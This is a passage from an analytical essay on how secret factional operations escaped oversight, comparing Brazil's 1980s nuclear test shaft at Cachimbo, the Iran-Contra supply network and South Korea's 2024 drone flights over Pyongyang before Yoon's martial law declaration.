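Another committee set up by the Physics Society found that the shaft's dimensions and geology ruled out waste storage, and that the shaft closely resembled those in which the United States tested weapons in Nevada. Pinguelli Rosa calculated that it could contain an explosion about as large as Hiroshima's. But the committee concluded that Brazil could not produce enough material for a bomb. A committee from the Society for the Advancement of Science was more careful and said that the conditions at the site were necessary but not sufficient for a nuclear test.

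In September 1986, a month after Folha's report, the CIA's *President Sarney and Brazil's Nuclear Policy* (1986) again found no political decision to build weapons, though one piece of intelligence in it suggested that Sarney was personally ambivalent. In 1987 Sarney announced that the navy could enrich uranium. The Aramar plant was enriching it to only about 2 percent, far below weapons grade, but José Goldemberg, a physicist who visited the plant, said that more centrifuges could bring it up to that level. This considerably weakened the physicists' main reason for doubting that a test was possible.

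### The Delta accounts and two inquiries

According to Nuclear Monitor's *Does Brazil have the Bomb?* (1994), the journalist Tania Malheiros, working for Folha, uncovered the Delta accounts in 1987. Her reporting set off a congressional investigation.

The first attempt to investigate the programme seems to have ended without a report. Senado Federal's *Resolução (SF) n° 184, de 1987* (1987), the official record of a Senate inquiry created that November, does not state the inquiry's subject, but the timing and the witnesses suggest it was the nuclear programme. The senators heard Nazaré in March 1988 and the president of Nuclebrás in May. They extended their deadline three times, and the inquiry expired in March 1989.

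A second inquiry had stronger legal and political backing. The 1988 constitution gave Congress the exclusive right to approve the executive's nuclear activities, and Fernando Collor, who became president in March 1990, had removed Nazaré from CNEN. In April the deputy Anna Maria Rattes asked for a joint congressional committee to find out, among other things, who operated the Delta accounts and where the money came from. Pinguelli Rosa, who had spent years criticising the programme from outside, became one of the committee's technical advisers.

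Witnesses disagreed about whom the secrecy had been aimed at. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, a former navy minister, presented the programme as a response to foreign pressure. Goldemberg, by then Collor's science secretary, said the secrecy was really meant to protect the programme from pressure at home and from competition for scarce money. Admiral Othon Pinheiro da Silva, who ran Aramar, claimed that the government and Congress had tacitly approved its aims and spending. His claim about the government, at least, has some support. The council had described the whole programme to the president in February 1985, and US analysts expected Sarney to increase its funding.

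The committee concluded that a secret, uncontrolled programme had been possible because CNEN held too many functions. It also concluded that the government had decided to build a nuclear device through the air force's Solimões project, though it could not date the decision. It did not call the programme illegal, because the work had begun under laws that permitted secret decrees. It wanted to protect the enrichment technology and proposed barring IAEA inspectors from sites outside the German agreement. It recommended moving the research institutes out of CNEN and leaving CNEN with licensing and inspection. Brazil has since created an autonomous nuclear safety authority, as Ferraz describes.

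### A test site, or a way to win funding

On 18 September 1990 Collor flew to Cachimbo with photographers and the heads of the three services and threw a shovelful of cement into the shaft. The New York Times reported that the shaft was 1,050 feet (320 metres) deep, the same figure Folha had printed four years earlier. Newspapers abroad reported that Brazil had uncovered and stopped a military plan to build an atomic bomb.

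For Arms Control Wonk's *Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes* (2014), Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, spoke to people who had been in and around the programme. They told him that Collor's officials had found the shafts worthless for a nuclear test because they were not vertical, had no cabling or other equipment, and were full of water at the bottom. One former official called them "in effect, a hoax". He said some officers had wanted government money for their nuclear projects and had drilled the holes to show that they were making progress.

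Sarney has given a different account. In a television interview in August 2005, he said he had first heard of the project when someone told him about a very deep hole in Pará, according to MercoPress (2005). Notife's *Admiten que la dictadura de Brasil planeó construir una bomba atómica* reports him as saying that the site was for testing an atomic bomb and that he had denied this in 1986 to avoid a dispute with Argentina. He said he had ordered the military to seal the shaft at once and to say that it was for nuclear waste. José Luiz Santana, whom Collor had put in charge of CNEN, told reporters that the military had continued after an order to stop in 1985, and by 1990 had nearly finished a bomb and was preparing to test it, according to Fox News.

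Santana's version is the hardest to accept. He didn't explain where the bomb material would have come from, and Goldemberg put the air force's work at about the level of an American master's student. Hibbs's witnesses are more plausible, but they spoke anonymously 24 years later, and some of the defects they described have other explanations. Chaves notes that General Denys has said Sarney's government had already sealed the shafts and Collor had them reopened for the cameras. Water could have collected in the meantime, or seeped in through the rock, as Tassinari had warned in 1986. A crooked shaft may only mean that CPRM, which had never drilled one so wide, did the job badly. The missing cables do show that no test was close, but they don't rule out that someone had wanted one.

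The two explanations are compatible. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes a "narrow faction" that wanted a Brazilian bomb, inside a wider military and civilian consensus that wanted only the option of building one. Officers in such a faction could have dug a test shaft partly to persuade the president to pay for everything else. The existence of a faction might also explain why the congressional committee found a decision to build a device and American analysts did not, because a faction's plan can look like a government decision in the air force's files even if the president never approved it.

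Folha knew the shaft's depth, contractor and imported equipment within weeks of its completion, but people who had worked for the government were still arguing about its purpose in 2014. Even an honest inspector at Cachimbo in August 1986 would have found only a new, empty hole, consistent with either an unfinished test site or a fake one. To tell which it was, he would have needed the orders and payments, which the air force, the National Security Council and CNEN held.

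## The United States, 1984–1986: the Iran-Contra supply network

The United States in the mid-1980s had most of the safeguards that Brazil lacked. Two congressional committees had access to intelligence secrets, the president had to notify Congress of covert operations, and reporters could print what they found. Even so, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), a White House body that advises the president, kept a guerrilla army supplied for two years after Congress cut off its funding.

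The guerrillas, known as the contras, were trying to overthrow Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Nobody planned to use them inside the United States, so they were less of a danger at home than the Black Reichswehr was in Germany. But the NSC staff acquired weapons, aircraft, money and a chain of command that Congress had not approved and could not see.

### What Congress had forbidden

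The Boland Amendments were limits that Congress attached to spending bills. They were named after Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the congressional investigators' full report, traces how Congress tightened the limits as the administration looked for ways around them.

The House passed the first Boland Amendment by 411 votes to 0 in December 1982. It barred the CIA and the Defense Department from helping armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". The administration interpreted this as referring only to the United States' purpose, which it said was not to overthrow the government, so it kept arming contras who did want to overthrow it. Congress capped the aid at $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year. In April 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had been involved in mining Nicaragua's harbours,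 which astonished many members of Congress.

The amendment that President Ronald Reagan signed on 12 October 1984 was much stricter. It covered the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities". None of them could spend available funds to support military operations in Nicaragua, "directly or indirectly". In August 1985 Congress allowed $27 million for food, clothing and medicine, but the ban on military aid lasted until October 1986.

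### The Enterprise

Reagan told his staff to keep the contras together "body and soul." His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, gave the job to Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, a Marine on the NSC staff. At first, North found funding while the contras handled the weapons purchases themselves. Saudi Arabia paid into an account controlled by the contra leader Adolfo Calero, who bought weapons through Richard Secord, a retired Air Force major general, and Secord's business partner, Albert Hakim. North wrote in an April 1985 memo that the force had grown from 9,500 people to more than 16,000 in ten months.

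North lost patience with the contras' management that summer. *Iran-Contra Affair* describes an all-night meeting in Miami where he complained that they might be wasting or pocketing the money. From then on he sent donations to a Swiss account that Hakim had set up. Secord and Hakim's organisation, which they called the Enterprise, bought the weapons and flew them in.

*The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of the independent counsel's report, includes an inventory from mid-1986, when North and Secord hoped to sell the operation to the CIA. Robert Dutton, who managed the flights, valued it at about $4.1 million and listed five aircraft, spare parts, munitions and a secret airstrip at Santa Elena in Costa Rica. The planes flew from Ilopango air base in El Salvador, and the operation had only 25 salaried employees. The Enterprise also owned a freighter, the Erria, which it had bought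 for about $320,000 through a Panamanian shell company.

Some of the front companies existed to deceive the contras. Secord and Hakim bought arms from a Portuguese firm called Defex, so they had a Liberian company set up under the name Defex S.A. and paid their own commissions into it. If the contras asked where the money had gone, the records would suggest that the supplier had received it.

The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) counted the money officials had raised for the contras, and the independent counsel's staff traced the funds that passed through the Swiss accounts.

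| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Raised from foreign governments, June 1984 to early 1986 | $34 million |
| Given by private donors, 1985–1986 | $2.7 million |
| Received by the Enterprise's Swiss accounts from the Iran and contra operations | More than $47.6 million |
| Paid from those accounts to the CIA for weapons sold to Iran | $12.2 million |
| Spent from those accounts on the contras | $17.6 million |
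| Left in the accounts when Switzerland froze them | $7.8 million |

The first two rows overlap with the third, because some of the donated money reached the Enterprise. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million of the $34 million.

Most of the Enterprise's income came from Iran. In 1985 Reagan let Israel sell American missiles to Iran, despite a US embargo, in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Israel advanced the Enterprise $1 million to transport 120 missiles that November. Only 18 went, and North told the Enterprise to spend the remaining $800,000 or so on the contras. In 1986 the United States sold missiles to Iran directly, with the Enterprise as its agent. The Enterprise took in $30.3 million that year from these sales and from replacement missiles for Israel, and kept about $16 million that belonged to the US government. North directed part of that money to the contras, a transfer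 that became known as "the diversion".

### Secret from Congress, known in Havana

Foreigners knew a good deal about the operation. Saudi Arabia was paying for it, Nicaragua's neighbours were in touch with the NSC staff throughout, and North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about it. But Secretary of State George Shultz did not hear about the Saudi money, because he had objected to asking other countries for help. The congressional committees concluded that the NSC staff had kept the operation secret so that Congress would not learn they were evading the law.

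Whether the president belonged to the faction is less clear. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel, found that officials had developed the policy at the highest levels, and that no member of the NSC had objected to keeping the contras alive despite the ban. But according to the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*, he could not prove that Reagan knew about the diversion or the extent of North's control over the supply flights. Reagan seems to have known about the aim and at least some of the funding, while North and Admiral John Poindexter, who replaced McFarlane in December 1985, knew the methods.

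Officials who might have discovered more had reasons not to. Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state for the region, later said he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions". The head of the CIA's Central American Task Force told the agency's station chief in Costa Rica, who was already helping to arrange the airstrip, that he was pleased with the plans but that the CIA could not become involved "directly or indirectly".

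Auditors could find little in the budget because Congress had never approved the money. The network gave arms dealers and licensing offices false papers. In March 1985 North had certificates from a Central American government stating that nearly $8 million of munitions were for its own forces, when they were actually going to the contras. *Iran-Contra Affair* recounts that when federal investigators came across parts of the network, North and Poindexter contacted their agencies and sometimes tried to delay them by suggesting that national security was at stake.

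The CIA bought weapons from the Enterprise, apparently without knowing it. In 1986 the agency paid $2.1 million, through a series of companies, for a cargo of arms aboard the ship Erria. CIA officials said they learned from a newspaper in January 1987 who owned the ship.

### The reports of 1985 and the denials

Reporters identified North's role before the supply flights began. On 10 June 1985 the Associated Press distributed a story by Robert Parry naming North as the White House contact for private fundraising. Two weeks later the Miami Herald quoted Edgar Chamorro, an ousted contra leader, as saying that North and a CIA officer had visited a contra base in 1984 and promised that the White House would "find a way" to keep the movement going. In August the New York Times cited unnamed administration officials as saying that North was giving the contras "direct military advice" and helping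 with supplies.

The stories did not mention Secord, whose name stayed out of the press until mid-1986. North had encouraged John Singlaub, a retired general who raised money for the contras, to seek publicity and act as a "lightning rod". North also had Calero tell a Miami Herald reporter that the reporter would never visit contra bases again if he printed anything derogatory about the contras' funding.

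Reagan responded to the New York Times story by saying "we're not violating any laws". In August, Representatives Michael Barnes and Lee Hamilton wrote to McFarlane to ask what North was doing. *Iran-Contra Affair* describes in unusual detail how the White House handled their letters.

Poindexter, then McFarlane's deputy, first chose North to draft the reply to Barnes, and later admitted he did so to withhold information. McFarlane decided to write the first reply himself instead and ordered a search for documents. The officer in charge kept the search narrow and left out the files in North's office, which she thought were mostly duplicates and drafts. The investigators found no evidence that she or her colleagues knew about the whole operation or meant to hide it.

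Even this search produced about 50 relevant documents, including six memos from North that McFarlane thought raised legitimate questions about compliance with the law. One described an attempt to get anti-aircraft missiles for the contras. Another had the false arms certificates attached. On 5 September McFarlane nevertheless assured Hamilton "with deep personal conviction" that his staff had never broken the letter or spirit of the law. North prepared five more similar letters, and McFarlane signed them.

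The House Intelligence Committee inquired again in the summer of 1986. Poindexter referred it to McFarlane's assurances from the year before. In August its members met North, who ran the operation, and relied on him to disclose it. He told them that he was neither raising money for the contras nor giving them military advice.

Some officials gave false assurances because they had not been told the truth. Langhorne Motley, Abrams's predecessor, told Congress that the administration was not asking other countries for money. His colleagues had hidden the contributions from him. A committee that judged witnesses by their sincerity would have had no reason to doubt him.

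### A legal opinion from a five-minute interview

The Intelligence Oversight Board, whose members the president appointed, was supposed to check that intelligence work was lawful. Its counsel, Bretton Sciaroni, wrote a secret opinion on 12 September 1985 that cleared the NSC staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attorney Gave North Opinion on Little Data* (1987), he had interviewed North for five minutes and the NSC's lawyer for half an hour, and had not seen crucial documents. He had never practised law before joining the board, and this was his first written opinion on legislation.

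Sciaroni admitted that the NSC looked like an agency covered by the amendment, but he decided that, because it coordinated policy and had no operational role, it was not "involved in intelligence activities". North was then running what he later called a "full-service covert operation". Sciaroni agreed at the hearings that he had relied on incorrect facts. He may have been a weak lawyer for the job, but a better one with the same information could have reached the same conclusion.

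His opinion cautioned that the ban might apply to North if the Defense Department paid North's salary, which it did. Poindexter later testified that "we were willing to take some risks" to keep the contras alive.

### Did the law bind the staff?

After the investigation began, the administration defended the NSC staff with much the same argument. It said that the NSC did not traditionally do intelligence work and that the amendment used a technical legal term that did not cover the NSC. Senator Orrin Hatch argued that if Congress had wanted to include the NSC, it would have named it. North added that the ban applied only to government money, which he had tried not to spend. Some defenders went further and argued that the Constitution did not let Congress stop a president's representatives from sharing information or talking to foreign governments on his behalf.

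The committees replied in *Iran-Contra Affair* that an agency's conduct decided whether the ban covered it. The NSC staff would have been exempt if they had kept to coordination and advice, but the ban applied once they took over the CIA's covert work, because they were then involved in intelligence activities. Otherwise the president could have avoided the ban by moving the same operation to another office. Boland had also told the House that the ban included salaries and even equipment an agency got for free.

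The committees' reading had support inside the government. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a Justice Department opinion on the Iran sales had said the NSC "clearly falls within the definition" of an intelligence agency. McFarlane had told Congress in 1985 that his staff were obeying the amendment. At the hearings he asked why they had worked so hard to get rid of the amendment if it did not apply to them. He had no immunity from prosecution, so it would have been safer for him to say that the law had never covered his staff.

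Hatch's point has some force because the wording was loose, but the staff's behaviour counts against them. They never asked the Justice Department or the White House counsel for an opinion. Poindexter kept Sciaroni's opinion secret because he feared that Congress would close the loophole if it found out. McFarlane and North denied that the operation existed, when they could have defended it if they sincerely believed it was legal. Walsh also concluded that the support for the contras had broken the law.

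The supply operation would have been unlawful even if Boland had not applied to it. A presidential order required the president to approve any covert operation personally in a written finding, and the law required that Congress be notified "in a timely fashion". The supply operation had no finding, and Congress was not notified. Reagan did sign findings for the arms sales to Iran, including one in December 1985 that tried to authorise a shipment already made, but he decided not to tell Congress. Poindexter destroyed the December finding a year later. The investigating committees thought that Congress's intelligence committees, if told of the sales, would probably have joined Shultz and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, in opposing them.

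### The aircraft and the magazine

On 5 October 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of Secord's cargo planes, which was carrying military supplies to the contras. They captured the only survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, a former US Marine. He said he was working for the CIA (Levin Center, *The Iran-Contra Affair*, 2022). The CIA did not employ him, but the US government was behind the flight.

Reagan and other officials denied any connection with the plane. Two senior CIA officers, Clair George and Alan Fiers, lied to Congress about the government's role to "keep the spotlight off the White House", as Fiers put it. These denials were harder to sustain than those of 1985 because Nicaragua had the wreckage and a living witness.

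The Lebanese magazine Ash-Shiraa exposed the other half of the affair on 3 November, when it reported that the United States had secretly sold arms to Iran. In a later article, Sciaroni called the magazine obscure and its claims incredible, and recalled that it had also described McFarlane's secret trip to Tehran. Reagan said the early reports of arms for hostages had "no foundation".

The shootdown exposed the contra flights and the magazine exposed the Iran sales, so neither discovery came from American oversight. Neither one revealed that the two operations were connected. North had failed to shred a memo about the diversion, and on 22 November a Justice Department official found it while helping Attorney General Edwin Meese with a hurried inquiry. Meese announced the connection three days later.

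Luck played a large part in the supply network's exposure. By October 1986 Congress had nearly finished restoring military aid, and North and Secord were already trying to sell their planes. If Hasenfus's plane had returned safely, the network might have shut down quietly within weeks, leaving only the press reports that the White House had denied.

### Why the later inquiries got further

Congress could have issued subpoenas in 1985 instead of accepting letters, but its only evidence against the national security adviser's assurances was newspaper stories, many of them anonymously sourced. By 1987 it had a crashed plane and an admitted diversion. The president's Democratic opponents also controlled both chambers by then, having won the Senate the day after Ash-Shiraa's story. Walsh was also harder for the White House to control than the Intelligence Oversight Board, because a panel of judges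 had appointed him.

The investigators no longer had to rely on what officials chose to tell them. North and Poindexter had destroyed many papers, but messages between them survived on the White House computer system. In one, from July 1986, North complained that the CIA did not want to be "tainted" by taking over the Enterprise's assets. The messages showed who had authority over the Enterprise, which was supposedly a private company.

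Investigators got the bank records more slowly. Hakim gave Congress financial records in 1987, but a wrong date in them hid an apparent equal split of profits between him and Secord. Secord, Hakim and others fought the release of Swiss records to Walsh, and the Los Angeles Times (1987) quoted a source who called their absence "a gaping hole in the investigation". Walsh received the Swiss records only in November 1987, about a year after the exposures.

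Congress gave North, Poindexter and Hakim immunity, so prosecutors could not use their testimony against them. In return, Congress heard from the people who had run the operation, and North admitted on television that his denials had been false. Juries convicted North in 1989 and Poindexter in 1990, but appeals courts overturned both convictions because the immunised testimony might have influenced the trials.

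The administration still had ways to limit the damage. It refused to declassify information that North needed for his defence, so the main conspiracy charge against him was dropped. Walsh obtained important notes by Weinberger and by aides to Shultz only in the early 1990s, too late for most prosecutions. In December 1992 President George Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, pardoned Weinberger before his trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Ties Reagan, Bush to Iran-Contra Cover-Up* (1994) reported that Reagan and Bush both rejected Walsh's conclusions as unfair.

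The congressional committees wanted every covert action to have a written finding, whichever agency ran it and whoever paid for it. They also wanted to expand the definition of covert action to include requests to foreign governments and private citizens, and to give the intelligence committees an audit staff. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, Bush vetoed a first attempt at reform in 1990 and signed a revised law in August 1991. Congress learns through findings only about operations that the president is willing to put in writing. North's operation had no finding, so to catch one like it the committees would have to rely more on auditors who could look for themselves.

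## South Korea, 2024: drone flights over Pyongyang and the military counterintelligence command

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, accusing opposition lawmakers of sympathising with North Korea. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but enough members got inside to vote the decree down, and his cabinet lifted it after about six hours. Two courts have since found that Yoon approved secret drone flights over Pyongyang that autumn, hoping to provoke North Korea into creating the emergency he needed.

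Yoon's faction built very little because Yoon was already commander-in-chief of a large army with its own Drone Operations Command. Oliver North, by contrast, had to find money, aircraft and crews for the contras. According to OhmyNews' *내란보다 중죄"… 특검, '평양 무인기' 윤석열 징역 30년 구형*, a report on the appeal hearings, the drone that crashed in the operation was worth about 29 million won, or roughly $20,000. An auditor looking for unexplained spending would have found almost nothing. The faction mainly had to hide why the drones were flying, and the general who ran military counterintelligence helped it do so.

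### From emergency powers to drone flights

According to a Dong-A Ilbo editorial on the verdict, the trial court found that from March 2024 Yoon met a small group at a secure government building in Seoul and discussed the need for emergency powers. The group included Kim Yong-hyun, his security chief, and Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command. Both had attended Yoon's high school, Chungam.

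In June and July 2024, Kim Yong-dae, the head of the Drone Operations Command, told Kim Yong-hyun about the command's combat experiments. Kim Yong-hyun was still guarding the president and had no authority over the command, so the court convicted Kim Yong-dae of leaking military secrets, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘평양 무인기 작전’ 윤석열, 선고 공판 출석* (2026).

Shortly after becoming defence minister in September, Kim Yong-hyun told Lieutenant General Lee Seung-o, head of operations at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to send drones into North Korea. The flights took place in October and November. The Drone Operations Command bypassed the normal chain of command and sent its plan straight to the presidential office under the title "Report for V", where "V" meant the president. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that the standing committee of the National Security Council was not consulted, and that the National Security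 Office, the president's own security staff, did not get the usual reports.

At his trial, Yoon pointed out that the National Security Office had never briefed him on the flights. The judges counted this against him because he was blaming officials who had not known about the operation, according to OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 윤석열 징역 30년... 변호인단 울먹 "재판이 이적행위"*.

Courts disagree about when the planning began. The judges in the drone case dated the start of the martial law discussions to around September 2024, while the court that tried Yoon for insurrection chose 1 December, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *법원 “윤, 계엄 3개월 전부터 준비”…내란죄 형량 무거워지나*. The March talks may have been too general for either court to count as planning. The date matters because flights in October could hardly have been preparation for a plan that nobody made until December.

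Much of the evidence is still secret. The trial court heard the case in private and opened only the sentencing to the public, when it said as little as possible about the flights. Public accounts therefore depend mainly on what the judges read out and what prosecutors chose to disclose.

### The service that should have investigated

The Defense Counterintelligence Command hunted spies and inspected the security of the armed forces' larger units. Until January 2026 it could also investigate insurrection and crimes that help a foreign enemy, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘세평 수집’ 방첩사 49년 만에 해체 공식화*. The courts later convicted Yeo of a crime that helps a foreign enemy, so in 2024 his own command was responsible for investigating it. An officer who suspected the defence minister of plotting would have had to report him to Yeo, one of the minister's partners.

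On 11 October 2024 North Korea publicly accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang. The next day, prosecutors say, Yeo learned that a military drone had crashed in Yeoncheon, a South Korean county near the border. He called it "a friendly drone" and ordered personnel to collect the aircraft and the photographs of it. Unlike the wreckage of the contra supply plane shot down over Nicaragua, this wreckage went to people who wanted to hide the operation. The soldiers who collected it may have noticed nothing odd, since any counterintelligence service would want to secure a crashed military aircraft.

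The court found that the other two defendants, Kim Yong-hyun and Kim Yong-dae, had falsified records to make it appear that a drone lost on the operation had crashed in training. An inspector who checked the unit's losses would have found a record of an ordinary accident. Kim Yong-dae said he falsified the records to keep the operation secure.

Notes on Yeo's phone from October 2024 were among the main evidence that he knew what the flights were for. One was about creating an unstable situation or seizing an opportunity that had arisen. Another listed Pyongyang and two nuclear facilities as targets where a loss of face would force the North to respond. Yeo told the appeal court that the judges had misread the notes, and that he had only been explaining to Kim Yong-hyun why people in the army opposed martial law. He also pointed out that his officers were changing posts, taking leave and going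 to staff dinners as usual on 3 December.

The words about seizing an opportunity leave some room for doubt, but a list of targets chosen to provoke a response is hard to explain as advice against martial law. The trial court also found that Yeo had discussed the timing and conditions of martial law with Kim Yong-hyun and had taken steps to keep the flights secret. Segye Ilbo's *전직 대통령 일반이적 헌정사 첫 단죄…"尹, 군사력 사적 사용* says the judges thought Yeo did not know the purpose of the operation. That is probably a mix-up, because other reports say this of Kim Yong-dae, and it would contradict the court's grounds for convicting Yeo.

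Yeo's command could also retaliate against officers who objected. Under him, it collected gossip about generals and drew up a blacklist based partly on their political leanings and birthplaces. A general might well have worried about his own file when deciding whether to report a suspicious order.

When Yoon declared martial law, the command helped to enforce it. *위헌적인 명령이라도 일단 따르고 몰랐다고 하면 된다?*, by the lawyer Park, describes how one of the command's senior officers sent 115 of its personnel to seize computer data from offices of the national election commission and from a private polling firm. The command was also assembling a team to arrest politicians.

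The same service had helped to overthrow a government before. In 1979 Major General Chun Doo-hwan ran its predecessor, the Defense Security Command, and led the investigation into the assassination of President Park Chung-hee. On 12 December he had the army's chief of staff arrested without the new president's approval and took control of the army. The investigation gave him the men to make the arrest and an official reason for it.

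### The officers who objected

Lee, the operations chief, opposed the flights from the start because he thought the situation did not justify them. Officers at the Joint Chiefs kept objecting after reports in October that a drone had crashed near Pyongyang. They warned that more flights could provoke the North needlessly, but Kim Yong-hyun ordered more.

The judges said that the Joint Chiefs had come to suspect the minister's intentions and had been deliberately slow to act. Otherwise, the judges thought, he might have sent drones more often, and they could not rule out that fighting would have followed. The officers could slow him down only because he needed them to pass on his orders, and a minister commanding a force run largely by AI might not need them.

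These officers came closer than any other watchdog inside the state to seeing and understanding the flights. They do not appear to have taken their suspicions outside the military while the flights continued. It is hard to say where they could safely have gone, since their superior was the minister who had given the orders, and the president above him had approved them. The court treated Lee and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Kim Myung-soo, as people the defendants had forced to do things that were not their duty.

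Prosecutors accepted that Kim Yong-dae, the drone commander, had not known the flights were meant to create conditions for martial law, and the court agreed. North Korea had given Kim Yong-hyun a believable reason for the operation, so he could let the commander see nearly all of it instead of dividing up the work as Brazil's nuclear planners had.

### North Korea's accusation

North Korea said the South had sent drones over its capital three times in October 2024 to drop propaganda leaflets. It put artillery units near the border on higher alert and threatened to retaliate. It released flight information pointing to the area around Baengnyeong, a South Korean island close to the North's coast.

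North Korea had seen the drones and correctly blamed the South for them, but few South Koreans had much reason to trust the North. Activists in the South had also been sending leaflets over the border for years, so people could suspect a private group. Kim Yong-hyun issued a vague denial, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the accusation, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIOS, *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). Honest defence ministries give the same answer about secret operations, so the public learned very little from it.

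North Korea's accusation would not have revealed the plot even to South Koreans who fully believed it. They would have learned only that the army was dropping leaflets on Pyongyang, which many people might have considered a fair reply to the North's own provocations.

### Lawmakers who predicted martial law

Opposition politicians suspected a plan for martial law before North Korea reported any drones. On 21 August 2024, nine days after Yoon nominated Kim Yong-hyun as defence minister, Kim Min-seok of the Democratic Party said publicly that he was convinced the government was preparing for martial law. He also said it had a local clash with the North in mind. On 1 September the party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, mentioned the talk of martial law in televised remarks before a meeting with Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's party.

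The next day, at Kim Yong-hyun's confirmation hearing, opposition members asked whether he had discussed martial law at a meeting with Yeo and the commanders of the special forces and the capital's garrison. He accused his questioners of political agitation. He said the public would not accept martial law and that he didn't think the army would obey it. The presidential office called Lee's remarks a fabricated rumour, and Han told Lee to produce evidence.

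That was a reasonable request, and the opposition had little evidence. It could point to the president's school friends in sensitive posts and to his speeches about "anti-state forces", but it had no order to show and no witness willing to be named. The accusation also came from Yoon's political enemies and concerned something South Korea had not experienced for more than forty years. Philipp Scheidemann had presented much stronger evidence in the Reichstag and fared no better.

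The lawmakers correctly inferred the purpose of the appointments from their pattern, but they had not found direct evidence of a plan. One successful prediction does not show how reliable the method is, since presidents often appoint old friends and opposition parties often suspect the worst. The warnings may still have helped. After three months of discussing martial law, lawmakers were perhaps quicker to understand what was happening on 3 December, when 190 of the Assembly's 300 members reached the chamber and all voted to end martial law.

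### What Washington knew

The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and works closely with its military, so it had better access than any other foreign government. The White House said on the day Yoon declared martial law that Seoul had not notified it in advance. The next day, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said that Yoon had "badly misjudged" the situation.

The United States had good reason to distance itself from a failed power grab, but its denial of advance knowledge is plausible. Most of Yoon's own cabinet found out only that evening, and he had little to gain by telling the Americans, who might have objected or warned somebody.

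The White House's statement was about the declaration of martial law, so it does not settle whether American intelligence had detected the planning or whether American officers knew that the drones over Pyongyang were South Korean. The officers certainly knew about North Korea's public accusation. Even if they had confirmed it, they would still have had to work out that the flights were aimed at politics in Seoul, and the Korean officers who suspected this were working for the people responsible.

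### Were the flights an answer to the balloons?

From May 2024, North Korea sent thousands of balloons carrying rubbish into the South. Yoon's lawyers said the drone flights over Pyongyang were a legitimate military response to 7,000 of these balloons, and asked how answering an attack could help the enemy.

The trial court noted that North Korea launched no balloons between 25 October and 17 November, but that the drones kept flying under Kim Yong-hyun's direction. It also noted that he had overruled the Joint Chiefs. The court concluded that he had ordered more flights because the North had not reacted strongly enough to the earlier ones.

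The gap in the balloon launches is, on its own, weaker evidence than the judges took it to be. An army can retaliate weeks after an attack, or continue operations during a lull to deter the next one. It is harder to reconcile the balloon defence with the decision to bypass the officials who normally advised the president on North Korea. The planners could have kept the drones secret from Pyongyang and still informed the National Security Office.

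On appeal, Kim Yong-dae said that his unit had begun modifying drones in June 2024 in response to the balloons and had reported this through the proper chain of command. He also said that he had attended no meetings about martial law and that the flights had ended in November, before Yoon declared it. Yeo's lawyers likewise argued that the drone operation began before any discussion of martial law.

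These arguments are compatible with much of the verdict. The drone project may have begun as honest retaliation for the balloons, and Kim Yong-hyun, who had already been hearing about the unit's experiments as the president's security chief, may have taken it over once he became minister. This would explain how the drone commander could believe the flights were retaliation while the minister was using that explanation as cover.

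Yoon said that nobody had told him about the flights. The court replied that they could not have gone ahead without his approval, and that Kim Yong-hyun had no reason to hide them from Yoon, with whom he had been discussing emergency powers since March. The "Report for V" supports this conclusion. Still, the published evidence against Yoon relies more on inference than the evidence against Kim Yong-hyun, whose orders other officers received and disputed.

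The offence of helping the enemy covers acts that damage South Korea's military interests, even without any cooperation with North Korea. The judges said the crash had exposed equipment and operating methods and led the North to strengthen its defences. Kim Yong-dae disputed part of this, saying the information North Korea released did not identify the unit that had launched the drone. The court did not think the loss of information was especially serious, but it gave heavy sentences because a crime of this kind could lead to many deaths or even the collapse of the state.

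### The sentences and the insurrection case

In November 2025, prosecutors indicted Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun and Yeo for benefiting the enemy. The Seoul Central District Court sentenced all four defendants on 12 June 2026, and the Seoul High Court reduced the sentences on 4 December.

| Defendant | Post during the flights | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | 30 years | 23 years |
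| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years | 23 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | 15 years | 10 years |
| Kim Yong-dae | Head of the Drone Operations Command | 3 years, suspended for 5 | 2½ years, suspended for 4 |

In June the judges gave Kim Yong-hyun five years more than prosecutors had asked for. Six months later the High Court upheld the finding that Yoon had wanted a pretext for martial law. It shortened Yoon's sentence because it treated abuse of power and benefiting the enemy as one offence (The Straits Times, *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*, 2026). It also considered the defendants' other criminal cases (Lee, *‘평양 무인기 작전’ 윤석열, 2심서 징역 23년으로 감형*, 2026).

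The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the High Court defined the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. This did not help Yoon, because the court found that the flights had caused such damage.

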